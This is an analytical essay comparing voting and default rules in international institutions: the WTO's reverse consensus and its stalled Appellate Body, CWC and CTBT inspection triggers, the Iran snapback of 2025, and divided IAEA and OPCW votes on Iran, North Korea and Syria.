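An appeal goes to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven people, three of whom hear each case. They consider only questions of law and have at most 90 days to report. Their report also takes effect unless all WTO members agree within 30 days to reject it. If the loser does not comply within a reasonable period (the guideline maximum is 15 months), the winner can ask for permission to retaliate by suspending trade concessions. Reverse consensus applies to that request too.

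The members can discuss a ruling, but they have almost no say in it. If a panel gets the law wrong, its report stands unless the appeal judges correct it. Governments that gave up their veto over reports therefore had good reason to want a right of appeal.

The two sides can also agree to ask for a delay. China brought a case over Türkiye's treatment of Chinese electric vehicles, which led to a report in July 2026. Both governments have since asked the other members for more time to negotiate, and in November the members gave them until 17 December. Such a delay needs ordinary consensus, so neither side can impose it on the other.

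### When the loser could block

The WTO replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed most world trade from 1948 to 1995. GATT panels also wrote reports, but the members had to adopt them by ordinary consensus, so in practice the losing party could veto a report. By 1988 even the European Community, which often used this veto, admitted that it might seem "illogical", according to *Arrested Norm Development*.

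The WTO's *GATT disputes*, a history published in 2018, counts 136 panel and working-party reports. Members adopted 96 of them, or 71 per cent. The losing state blocked 28. Nine never came up for adoption, and the remaining three had an unclear or intermediate status.

So the veto did less damage than one might expect. Most governments that lost a case let the report through, probably because they expected to bring cases of their own and wanted other losers to do the same. The figures may make the old system look better than it was, though, because a government that expected a veto had less reason to start a case, and the count leaves out cases that nobody brought.

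Large economies let fewer reports through. The history lists the accused party in each case, which allows the following comparison.

| Accused party | Reports | Not adopted | Share not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Community | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| United States | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| All others | 61 | 8 | 13% |

Some of the 40 unadopted reports failed for reasons other than a veto by the accused, so the table somewhat overstates the blocking. But the gap between the two largest trading powers and everyone else is wide. Every state formally had a veto, but powerful states benefited most from it, as they did in the disarmament forums in Geneva.

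The share of reports that members adopted also fell, from all of them in the early 1960s and early 1970s to 11 of 27 from 1990 to 1995. *U.S. Blocks Adoption of Panel Ruling Against Its Trade Law* (Raghavan, 1989) describes the United States blocking one report for the fifth time. The panel had found that American law discriminated against imported goods in patent disputes. The United States allowed the report's adoption that November, so a block was not always final. Raghavan (1993) reported in October 1993 that more disputes were reaching GATT but fewer were being resolved, because the losing side often held up adoption or failed to carry out the ruling.

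By then the United States and the European Community were negotiating a system in which neither would have a veto. Elsig and Eckhardt (2015), who interviewed some of the negotiators, trace the change to what the two had learned from GATT cases in the 1980s. They were the parties most often accused, but they were also among the most frequent accusers, and an accuser gains from a rule that stops the loser from blocking a ruling. A state that expects only to be accused would find such a rule less attractive. The WTO is therefore a doubtful model for arms control, where some governments expect only to be accused.

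### An appeal to an empty court

The WTO's rules apply reverse consensus to panels, reports and retaliation, but not to the appointment of appeal judges. The Dispute Settlement Body "shall" fill vacancies as they arise, but it needs ordinary consensus to do so because the rules make no exception for this decision. Judges serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once. A single WTO member can therefore empty the court by blocking new appointments until the sitting judges' terms expire.

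The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, and by December 2019 fewer than three judges remained, too few to hear a new appeal. Members may not consider a panel's report for adoption until any appeal against it is complete, and no new appeal can be completed without enough judges. A losing party can now block a ruling by appealing "into the void", as trade lawyers call it, much as it could under GATT by objecting.

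The United States objects to the judges' conduct. In 2020 the US Trade Representative's office (USTR) accused them of repeatedly missing the 90-day deadline and breaking the rules that members had set for them. In November 2026 the United States again said that the appeal court had created new rights and obligations, and recalled 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The complaint points to a real difficulty with reverse consensus. The WTO's rules forbid rulings to add to members' obligations, but a government that thinks a ruling has done so cannot get it rejected, because the winner will object. The United States still had a veto only over appointments, and using it took the appeal court away from every other member as well.

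At the same November meeting, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies. The United States refused and added that it could not accept a fully operating court during reform talks.

The United States has also used the gap. On 30 January 2026 a panel ruled against tax credits that reward the use of domestic content under the Inflation Reduction Act, an American climate law. Naidu (2026) reports in *Into the Void* that the panel found breaches of three WTO agreements. Washington appealed on 24 February, at the meeting where it blocked appointments for the 95th time, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026).

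Other governments do the same. Indonesia appealed into the void after losing a case to the European Union (EU) over raw materials, and the EU complained in *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026) that the appeal had blocked a final and binding resolution. In another dispute with Indonesia, the EU called a panel's findings unpersuasive and promised more detail "when an appeal instance becomes available". An encyclopedia entry, *Appellate Body*, cites a WTO count of 32 rulings appealed into the void by April 2025.

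Not every losing party does this. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, found that from 2020 to 2022 some took their appeals to arbitration and others did not appeal at all. The arbitration scheme, which the EU and other members set up in 2020, replaces the Appellate Body for disputes among its participants. Cambodia became the 62nd participant in September 2026, and participants now account for 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). China and the EU take part, but the United States does not, nor does Indonesia, which turned down the EU's invitations.

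One proposed fix, which members discussed in October 2026, is to make panel reports final. The losing party could then neither appeal a report nor block it, but nobody could correct legal mistakes made by the three panellists.

Treaty drafters who want findings to stand by default would have to check the decision rule for every step that leads to a finding. Even if an accused state could not block a finding's adoption alone, it could still prevent findings by withholding consensus on the inspectors' budget or on the appointment of the experts who write the reports.

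### Inspections that go ahead unless stopped

Arms control treaties have used a similar rule for inspections, which commit members to less than a verdict does. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another can ask the OPCW's Executive Council to clarify the matter. If its doubts remain after 60 days, it can seek a special session of all the parties. It can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site that the accused state has no right to refuse.

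A challenge inspection does not need the Council's approval. *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, explains that the Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so. It may do this only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. If the Council cannot agree or does not meet in time, the inspection goes ahead.

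Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, since three-quarters of the Council's 41 members is 30.75. Eleven states can prevent this by voting no, abstaining or being absent. The accusing and accused states may not take part in the decision, so if both sit on the Council, 39 states are left to vote. The convention requires three-quarters of "all its members", which suggests that the threshold stays at 31 and that nine states could then prevent the Council from stopping the inspection. If the Council left the two states out of the total, the threshold would be 30 and it would take ten.

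The nuclear test ban treaty has the opposite default. Article IV allows an on-site inspection only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members vote for it, and the Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving a request. Twenty-two members can therefore prevent an inspection, again without voting against it.

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear test ban |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the council | 41 | 51 |
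| If the council is divided or silent | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Votes required | 31 to stop it | 30 to approve it |
| States needed to prevent an inspection | 31 | 22 |
| States needed to protect an inspection | 11, or 9 to 10 if accuser and accused both have seats | 30 |

If 29 members of the test ban's Council voted for an inspection, none voted against and 22 abstained, the inspection would not go ahead. With the same proportions in the chemical weapons Council, it would go ahead immediately, since nobody would have voted to stop it.

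Under the test ban treaty, the default changes once an inspection is under way. The team sends the Council a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all members, 26 of the 51, votes to end it. The drafters evidently wanted it to be hard to send inspectors into a country but also fairly hard to withdraw them before they had finished.

Neither rule has had a real test. The test ban is not in force, and no state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the chemical weapons treaty took effect in 1997. Governments have had opportunities to request one. In April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions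 their choice of one target.

The voting rule cannot explain this reluctance, since the accuser would need so little support. A more likely reason is that a request is a public accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused has had time to remove evidence, the accuser looks careless and the accused can claim that it has been cleared. Accusers may also fear inspections of their own sites in return. Clarification requests and the OPCW's own fact-finding missions carry less of this risk. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but there is no way to confirm this from the record.

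### The Iran snapback

The best-known use of a switched default in arms control concerned sanctions. In 2015 Iran and six powers agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Western governments worried that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore UN sanctions.

Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, solved this with a mechanism that diplomats called "snapback". Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". Thirty days later, the old sanctions would return unless the Council had adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions because it needed no resolution, but Britain, France or the United States could veto a resolution to continue the relief.

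Snapback did not require any body to find Iran in breach first. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports that, in the debate of 19 September 2025, the British representative said the procedure required only a participant's notification. The IAEA Board had found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement that June, but snapback did not depend on that finding. The mechanism thus went further than reverse consensus at the WTO, where an independent panel must rule before anything becomes automatic.

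In 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, but nearly all the other Security Council members treated its notice as invalid because it had left the nuclear deal two years earlier.

Britain, France and Germany sent their notification to the Security Council on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire. They offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September. France replied that Iran still had not been open about the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. The Europeans had won a concession by threatening automatic sanctions, but it was less than they wanted, and they had little time to wait for more before the resolution expired.

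South Korea, as the Council's president for the month, put the required draft to a vote on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine states voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the resolution by six months, until April 2026. That proposal failed by the same count, 4 to 9 with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

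Neither draft came close to the nine yes votes it needed, so the Western vetoes made no difference. The switched default decided the outcome, because sanctions would return unless the Council voted to extend relief. If the three European governments had instead needed a resolution to impose sanctions, the nine states on their side would have been exactly enough, but Russia or China could still have vetoed it. Some of the nine might not have voted for it either, since Sierra Leone, Panama and Somalia all stressed diplomacy, and refusing to extend relief is easier than voting for sanctions.

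The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September. They include an arms embargo, restrictions on ballistic missiles, asset freezes and a ban on transfers of nuclear technology, according to Massoud (2025), in *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*. Britain's representative told the Council that all UN members had to comply.

Russia's representative said on 26 September that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," and that Resolution 2231 would lapse on 18 October. His main legal argument was that Britain, France and Germany were "chronic violators" of the deal themselves and so had no grounds to invoke it. China blamed the United States, saying its withdrawal in 2018 had left Iran no choice but to scale back its own compliance. It also pointed to "major discrepancies" among Council members over whether the Europeans had validly triggered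 the mechanism. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called any revival of the sanctions "null and void".

The New Region's *UN Security Council votes to reimpose Iran sanctions* (2025) reports that Iran's foreign ministry also complained that the move was "carried out without consensus". This was the weakest objection, because Iran had accepted a procedure designed to work without consensus. The argument that a state in breach cannot punish another's breach is more serious. Lawyers recognise such a principle in treaty law, and the Council's response to the American notice in 2020 had shown that members did not regard every notice as valid. But the three European states, unlike the United States, had never left the deal, and Resolution 2231 did not require a participant to prove its own good conduct before giving notice.

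No court has automatic jurisdiction over the argument, and the Council could not settle it either. Russia and China lacked the votes to declare the sanctions void, and the Western members could not make them enforce measures they said did not exist. The committees that supervise UN sanctions normally work by consensus, so a permanent member that rejects the sanctions can also hold up their enforcement, much as the United States has held up trade appeals. Snapback works only once, so when the IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, any new measures again required nine votes and no veto.

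## Simple majority votes at the IAEA

The IAEA Board's referral of Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026 passed by a simple majority, 23 votes to 3. One of the 35 members could not vote because it was behind on its dues, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) mistakenly says that such a resolution requires two-thirds of the whole Board. Under that rule, the referral would have failed by one vote.

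### How the Board counts

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, which covers noncompliance, sets no voting rule, so the Board follows its general rule in Article VI.E, a simple majority of those present and voting. Article XII.C refers to the "recipient State" because its drafters had in mind countries that receive nuclear materials through the agency. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) accept the same procedure through their safeguards agreements with the IAEA.

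Besides the budget, the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* list a few subjects that need a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, such as appointing the Director General and changing or suspending the rules themselves. Findings of noncompliance and referrals are not on the list. The Board could add them by a simple majority.

The quorum is two-thirds of the members, or 24 governors, and a governor who abstains still counts toward it. Since abstentions do not count as votes, one yes vote and 23 abstentions would in theory be enough to find a state in noncompliance. Opponents could try to prevent a vote by breaking the quorum, but at least 12 members would have to stay away.

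Opponents can also try to block or weaken a draft before the final vote. They can move to adjourn the debate or argue that the Board has no power to adopt the text. They can also ask for separate votes on its parts, which might let them remove the finding and leave the criticism around it. A simple majority decides these motions too, so sponsors with 18 firm votes can defeat all of them.

Sponsors without firm votes take a bigger risk, because if they lose, the Board cannot reconsider the proposal for four months unless two-thirds of those voting agree. Sponsors might get round this by rewording the draft, but the rule is still a reason not to call a vote too early.

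The Board normally meets in private and votes by show of hands, so many published tallies come from diplomats who were in the room.

### The contested votes

The table shows the main divided votes since 1993 in which the Board found a state in noncompliance, restated a finding or referred one. It leaves out the 1991 finding on Iraq because the Security Council had already ordered Iraq to disarm. Where a row adds up to fewer than 35, the missing members were absent or could not vote.

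| Date | State and decision | Yes | No | Abstained | Yes votes as share of the Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 1993 | North Korea: finding and referral | 28 | 2 | 4 | 80% |
| 12 February 2003 | North Korea: further finding and referral | 31 | 0 | 2 | 89% |
| 24 September 2005 | Iran: finding | 22 | 1 | 12 | 63% |
| 4 February 2006 | Iran: referral | 27 | 3 | 5 | 77% |
| 9 June 2011 | Syria: finding and referral | 17 | 6 | 11 | 49% |
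| 12 June 2025 | Iran: finding | 19 | 3 | 11 | 54% |
| 10 June 2026 | Iran: finding restated | 21 | 3 | 10 | 60% |
| 9 September 2026 | Iran: referral | 23 | 3 | 8 | 66% |

The Syrian case shows that a finding can pass with yes votes from fewer than half of the Board's members. It concerned a building at Dair Alzour that Israel bombed in 2007 and that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been an undeclared reactor. If all 11 abstainers had voted no, the vote would have tied 17–17 and the finding would have failed. In every other row, the yes votes outnumber the no votes and abstentions combined.

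A large majority on the Board has not guaranteed action by the Security Council. After the 1993 finding, the Council asked North Korea to reconsider its decision to leave the NPT but imposed no sanctions. Nobody voted against the second North Korean referral, in 2003, yet the Council took no action until 2006, when North Korea tested missiles and then a nuclear device. After the finding on Syria, which Russia and China had both voted against, the Council held a briefing but took no further action.

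### Iran's first finding and referral, 2005 and 2006

In November 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had hidden nuclear work from inspectors for many years. It had imported uranium without declaring it, tested centrifuges and lasers for enrichment, and separated a small amount of plutonium. The Board put off a finding for nearly two years, during which Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend its enrichment work. But in August 2005 Iran restarted the plant at Isfahan that prepares uranium for enrichment, and the next month the three governments put a finding to a vote.

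The resolution of September 2005 found Iran in noncompliance but put off reporting it to the Security Council until a later meeting. Russia and China were among the 12 members that abstained. Both had vetoes on the Council and neither was yet convinced, so the sponsors had good reason to delay the referral.

Iran's parliament responded in November with a bill to end voluntary cooperation with inspectors if the Board referred the case. In January 2006 Iran broke the IAEA's seals at its Natanz enrichment plant and said it would resume research there. This helped persuade Russia and China. At the end of the month, they agreed with the other permanent members and Germany that the Board should report Iran, provided the Security Council took no action before March. All five permanent members voted for the referral on 4 February, and only Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against.

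Iran then stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and restarted enrichment within days. It still allowed routine inspections of its declared sites.

The Security Council issued a statement at the end of March, made suspending enrichment a legal obligation in July, and imposed its first sanctions on 23 December 2006. It had adopted six resolutions on the case by 2010. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes a pattern in which Iran did not do what the Council required and more sanctions followed.

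Iran had a test line of 164 centrifuges in early 2006 and had installed about 19,000 by 2013. The 2015 nuclear deal allowed it to keep enriching uranium within limits. In return for those limits and closer inspection, the Council dropped its original demand, which Iran had never fully met. The referral started the process that led to the deal, but the deal took more than nine years and also depended on American and European sanctions that went well beyond the UN's.

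### What the Board found in June 2025

The next finding came from an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. The IAEA's resolution of 12 June, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), reports the inspectors' conclusion that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The inspectors also concluded that the three sites had been part of a secret, organised programme that ran until the early 2000s.

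From 2009 to 2018, Iran kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from that programme at Turquzabad. Inspectors do not know where it went afterwards. They also could not account for some of the uranium that Iran used in metal-making experiments between 1995 and 2000. Iran cleaned up sites and gave explanations that the inspectors considered inaccurate, while insisting that it had declared everything.

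On this basis, the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to noncompliance. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons, and that the case raised questions for the Security Council. It did not find that Iran had diverted material or was building a bomb.

As in 2005, the Board put off deciding "the timing and content" of its report to the Security Council. Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which the resolution also cites, is less strict than the Statute's "shall report". Under Article 19, the Board "may" report Iran when the IAEA cannot rule out diversion, and must give Iran every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. The Board therefore had some legal basis for waiting, although the sponsors regarded the report as mandatory.

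China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted no, and two members did not vote, according to DW. Iran replied that it would open a new enrichment site and install better centrifuges at the underground Fordow plant.

Iran had responded to earlier criticism from the Board in much the same way. In June 2022 it removed 27 of the agency's surveillance cameras. After the November 2022 resolution, it began enriching uranium at Fordow to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. After the November 2024 resolution, it announced that it would start up more advanced centrifuges. Iran may have planned some of these steps anyway and used the votes as an occasion to take them. Even so, the Board's members could expect a vote against Iran to reduce inspectors' access or lead to more enrichment.

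### Which June?

Murphy dates the Board's recent finding to 12 June 2025, while the Arms Control Association dates it to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into bombed sites.

The resolutions show that Murphy is right. In the June 2025 text, the Board "finds" that Iran's failures constitute noncompliance. In the June 2026 text, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board only "recalls" that finding and regrets that Iran has not remedied the noncompliance over the past 12 months. The later text adds complaints about inspectors' lack of access to bombed sites and enriched uranium, which may explain the confusion.

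The Board made its finding the day before Israel's first strikes in June 2025, and the finding concerned Iran's conduct since 2019, so the American and Israeli attacks cannot explain that conduct. After the referral, however, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that Iran had committed no noncompliance and that what others called noncompliance resulted from the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

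Baghaei's argument has more force against the later complaints. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA told the Board that safe access to the bombed plants was "materially impossible". The United States and its three European partners answered in a joint statement (Farrey, 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*) that, according to the agency, no technical or safety reason now kept inspectors out. With fighting under way again in 2026, some visits might not have been safe. But the danger to inspectors does not explain why Iran also refused to report on its stocks of enriched uranium.

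### Fifteen months before the referral

According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the sponsors' joint statement introducing the referral, the Board delayed its report in June 2025 because many members wanted to give Iran more time, and delayed it again in September, November, March and June. The United States and Iran were still negotiating in June 2025, and the resolution expressly supported their talks.

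The sponsors probably also had a tactical reason that their statement does not mention. Until the autumn of 2025, the three European governments could still use snapback to restore sanctions without facing a Russian or Chinese veto, which a referral would not have let them do. Once the sanctions had returned, the sponsors had less reason to hurry to send the Security Council a report that might produce no new ones.

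Iran's cooperation got worse. In late June 2025 it suspended work with the agency under a new law, citing the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks. That September it signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections might resume, but the agreement lasted only until the Board's next vote.

Iran Daily's *Tehran decries IAEA’s ‘illegal’ resolution, vows countermeasures* reported that vote, on 20 November 2025, as 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions. The resolution has the same title as the one in June, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*. Besides making demands of Iran, it asked the Director General to resume reporting under the six restored Security Council resolutions and to send those reports to the Council as well. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reported that Iran then formally cancelled the Cairo agreement.

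The June 2026 resolution demanded full information and access "without delay". Russia, China and Niger voted against it, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). Citing the Director General's next report, the sponsors said Iran had since given inspectors no information about its declared facilities and no access to any of them. FDD wrote in September that inspectors could still visit the Russian-built power plant at Bushehr. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but the uranium that worried the Board was not kept at Bushehr.

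By September the sponsors had concluded that more time was unlikely to change Iran's course. They said the referral served "one narrow purpose", to carry out the Board's duty under the Statute. If reporting is a duty, it is odd that the Board needed another vote and that 11 members declined to support it. Russia, China and Iran denied any such duty, and their joint statement said the referral "lacks a legal basis".

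Iran warned two days before the vote that it would retaliate, but its response was milder than in 2006. Its ambassador told reporters that "Iran will cooperate only to the extent that circumstances and safety permit," according to Gulf News' *Move seen as symbolic as Russia, China poised to block new sanctions*. About two weeks later, President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Iran may have held back because it had little inspection access left to withdraw. Its main remaining threat was to leave the NPT.

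### The referrals of 2006 and 2026 compared

Both times, the sponsors gained yes votes by waiting between the finding and the referral, going from 22 to 27 in 2005–06 and from 19 to 23 in 2025–26. Some of the recent increase may reflect new members, because about half of the Board's elected seats change hands each year. More importantly, the earlier delay won over Russia and China, but they voted no every time in 2025 and 2026.

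China and Russia had made their position in the Security Council clear before the referral. In June 2026 they voted against even holding a meeting on the Iranian case, but lost by 11 to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations. They could not veto the decision because it was procedural. During the debate, Liberia's representative warned of the consequences when the Council lets procedural disagreement become "a substitute for action".

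*Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the two countries opposed a push to revive the committee overseeing the restored sanctions the day after the Board's vote in September. A week later, they vetoed an American draft in the Security Council that would have extended the mandate of the experts who monitor those sanctions. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) gives the result as 11 in favour, 2 against and 2 abstaining. The same vote would have passed easily in the IAEA Board.

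This vote is the best available evidence of how the Council would treat new sanctions, although it was not a vote on the referral, since the experts' mandate was about to expire anyway. Russia repeated at the meeting that the Council's role had ended when Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025. If two permanent members do not accept that existing sanctions are in force, they are very unlikely to agree to more.

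The General Assembly discussed the veto on 1 October, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The Security Council met on 27 October to follow up on the referral, and IAEA chief Rafael Grossi again asked Iran for immediate access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), an AFP report on that meeting, says the referral was seen as largely symbolic.

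Seven weeks without Council action would prove little by itself, because the Council's first statement after the 2006 referral came only in the eighth week. But by then the permanent members had agreed that the Council should take up the case, and they do not agree on that now.

The 2026 referral also could add less than the 2006 one. In 2006 Iran was under no UN sanctions, so the Council could put new pressure on it. By 2026 the old sanctions had returned, in the view of the Western governments, and the Council had been receiving the Director General's reports for months. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) notes that the referral did not itself impose further sanctions.

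Under the simple majority rule, one or two states could not stop the Board's majority from stating publicly that Iran had broken its obligations, and it did so before the attacks gave Iran another explanation. No voting rule could have made Iran comply or bound the Security Council. Matching the 27 yes votes of 2006 would not have improved the prospects for new sanctions unless Russia and China had also voted yes.

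## Two-thirds votes at the chemical weapons organisation

The OPCW needs more votes than the IAEA to find a state in breach, and its two decision-making bodies treat abstentions differently. An abstention in the Executive Council helps the accused state as much as a no vote does, while one in the Conference of all members has no effect on the result. Syria's case went through both bodies between 2016 and 2026.

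### Two ways to count two-thirds

The organisation's Executive Council needs 28 yes votes from its 41 members to decide a matter of substance, so any 14 members can block a draft. Questions of procedure need only 21. If members dispute whether a question is one of substance or procedure, Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention treats it as substance unless 28 members vote otherwise, so sponsors can't avoid the higher threshold by calling a finding procedural.

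The Conference needs only two-thirds of those present and voting. The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* (2021) explains that members vote aloud in a roll call, and that a delegate who has left the room can still vote by returning before the call ends.

The two bodies probably need different rules because their attendance differs so much. Council members keep permanent delegations in The Hague, and all 41 took part in the Council's main votes on Syria. Many other members have no delegation there. When the Conference suspended Syria's rights in 2021, 43 of the 193 members had not registered for the session, and another 14 missed the roll call or had lost their vote over unpaid dues, which left 136. If the decision had required two-thirds of the whole membership, or 129 votes, any eight of the 136 could have blocked it by abstaining.

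### Twenty-eight votes in November 2016

Syria joined the convention in 2013, during its civil war, and agreed to give up its chemical weapons, but chemical attacks continued. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team run with the OPCW, to identify those responsible. By October 2016 the team had concluded that Syria's armed forces used toxic chemicals in three attacks, in April 2014 and March 2015, and that the militant group Islamic State used sulphur mustard in another.

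The United States submitted a draft decision on Syria to the OPCW Council on 5 October. On 14 October it asked the Council to suspend the session, and members agreed by 23 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Eighty-Third Session of the Executive Council* (2016). Twenty-three votes were enough for a procedural question, but the draft itself needed 28. The vote to suspend only roughly indicates how members would have voted on the draft, but the United States is unlikely to have asked for a delay if it had been sure of 28 votes.

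In early November, Spain submitted a compromise. It dropped a reference to sanctions against those responsible, according to sources quoted in VOV's *Watchdog condemns Syrian government, IS use of banned chemical weapons*. The United States withdrew its draft, and on 11 November the Council adopted Spain's text by 28 votes to 4, with 9 abstentions. Russia, China, Iran and Sudan voted against it. Space War's *Watchdog slams Syria, IS for toxic arms use* quotes a source who told AFP that the sponsors called the vote once they saw that "an overwhelming majority" supported them. They had exactly the number of votes they needed, so the text would have failed if one of the 28 had abstained, even with only four states opposed. Under the Conference's rule, it would have needed 22 of the 32 votes cast, six fewer than it received.

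The Council condemned the use of chemical weapons that the investigators had reported, and said it violated the convention. It also ordered new inspections, including visits twice a year to two Syrian research centres. The text (OPCW, 2016) ends with a clause stating that it "does not create any precedent for the future". The sponsors gave up little by including this clause, and it may have reassured governments that feared similar action against themselves.

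Russia's ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, called the evidence superficial and objected to the vote itself. In Shulgin (2016), *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, he said the result had "led to a schism within our Organisation". He also argued that Syria should have been allowed to carry out a national investigation first. That would have left the Syrian government, which had already denied everything, to investigate its own armed forces.

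The condemnation did not stop the attacks. In March 2017, four months later, the Syrian air force used sarin, a nerve agent, at the town of Ltamenah. On 4 April it used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun. The Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed Syria for Khan Shaykhun, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the Mechanism's mandate in the Security Council. The OPCW still had a team that could establish whether an attack had taken place, but it had no authority to name the attacker.

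### How the Conference replaced the vetoed investigators

No state has a veto in the OPCW Conference, and any member can obtain a special session with the support of a third of the membership. At such a session in June 2018, members voted by 82 to 24, with 27 abstentions, to create the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which would name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The proposal needed 71 of the 106 votes cast, and it passed with the support of 42 per cent of all members.

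China complained two years later, in its *Explanation of Vote on the Draft Decision* (2020), that some states had "forcibly pushed" the decision through by a vote. Russia still rejects the decision. In October 2025 its ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the Council that any effort to identify violators went beyond the convention, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025). Although the convention does not mention a team that names attackers, the Conference's majority had a reasonable legal basis for creating one, because Article VIII requires the Conference to review compliance and lets it take decisions on any question related to the convention.

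### The finding of 2020 and the suspension of 2021

The IIT's first report, in April 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. According to *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons* (Masterson, 2020), part of the evidence was that the sarin shared a chemical signature with samples that OPCW laboratories had kept from Syria's declared stockpile.

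On 9 July 2020 the Council acted on the report by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. TRT World's *Chemical weapons watchdog to take action on Syria sarin attacks* (2020) names Russia, China and Iran as the three opponents. Masterson calls this decision the OPCW's most formal finding of a violation since the convention took effect in 1997. The Council also reasoned that if Syria had used these weapons, its claim to have declared and destroyed all of them could not be true. It gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the attacks, disclose whatever else it still had and correct its original declaration. In October the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of this.

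Syria ignored the Council's request, which allowed the Conference to suspend it under Article XII. The accusers therefore had to meet the Council's harder voting rule before they could use the Conference's easier one. If two of the 29 members that voted for the request in July had abstained, the request would have failed and the Conference could not have used this power.

The Conference voted on 21 April 2021, after negotiations on a consensus text had failed. It suspended Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Syria could vote on its own case and voted no, as did Russia and China (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). The 87 yes votes were 85 per cent of the votes cast but only 45 per cent of the 193 members.

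| Date | Body and proposal | Yes | No | Abstained | Yes votes needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Council: suspend the session | 23 | 3 | 13 | 21 | 2 to spare |
| November 2016 | Council: condemn chemical attacks in Syria | 28 | 4 | 9 | 28 | None to spare |
| April 2018 | Council: Russian proposal on Salisbury | 6 | 15 | 17 | 28 | 22 short |
| June 2018 | Conference: create the IIT | 82 | 24 | 27 | 71 | 11 to spare |
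| July 2020 | Council: finding against Syria | 29 | 3 | 9 | 28 | 1 to spare |
| April 2021 | Conference: suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | 68 | 19 to spare |

At least 87 per cent of the votes cast in each of the two Council decisions on Syria were in favour, a higher share than in either Conference decision. Each Council decision would still have failed with two fewer yes votes, because nine members abstained each time.

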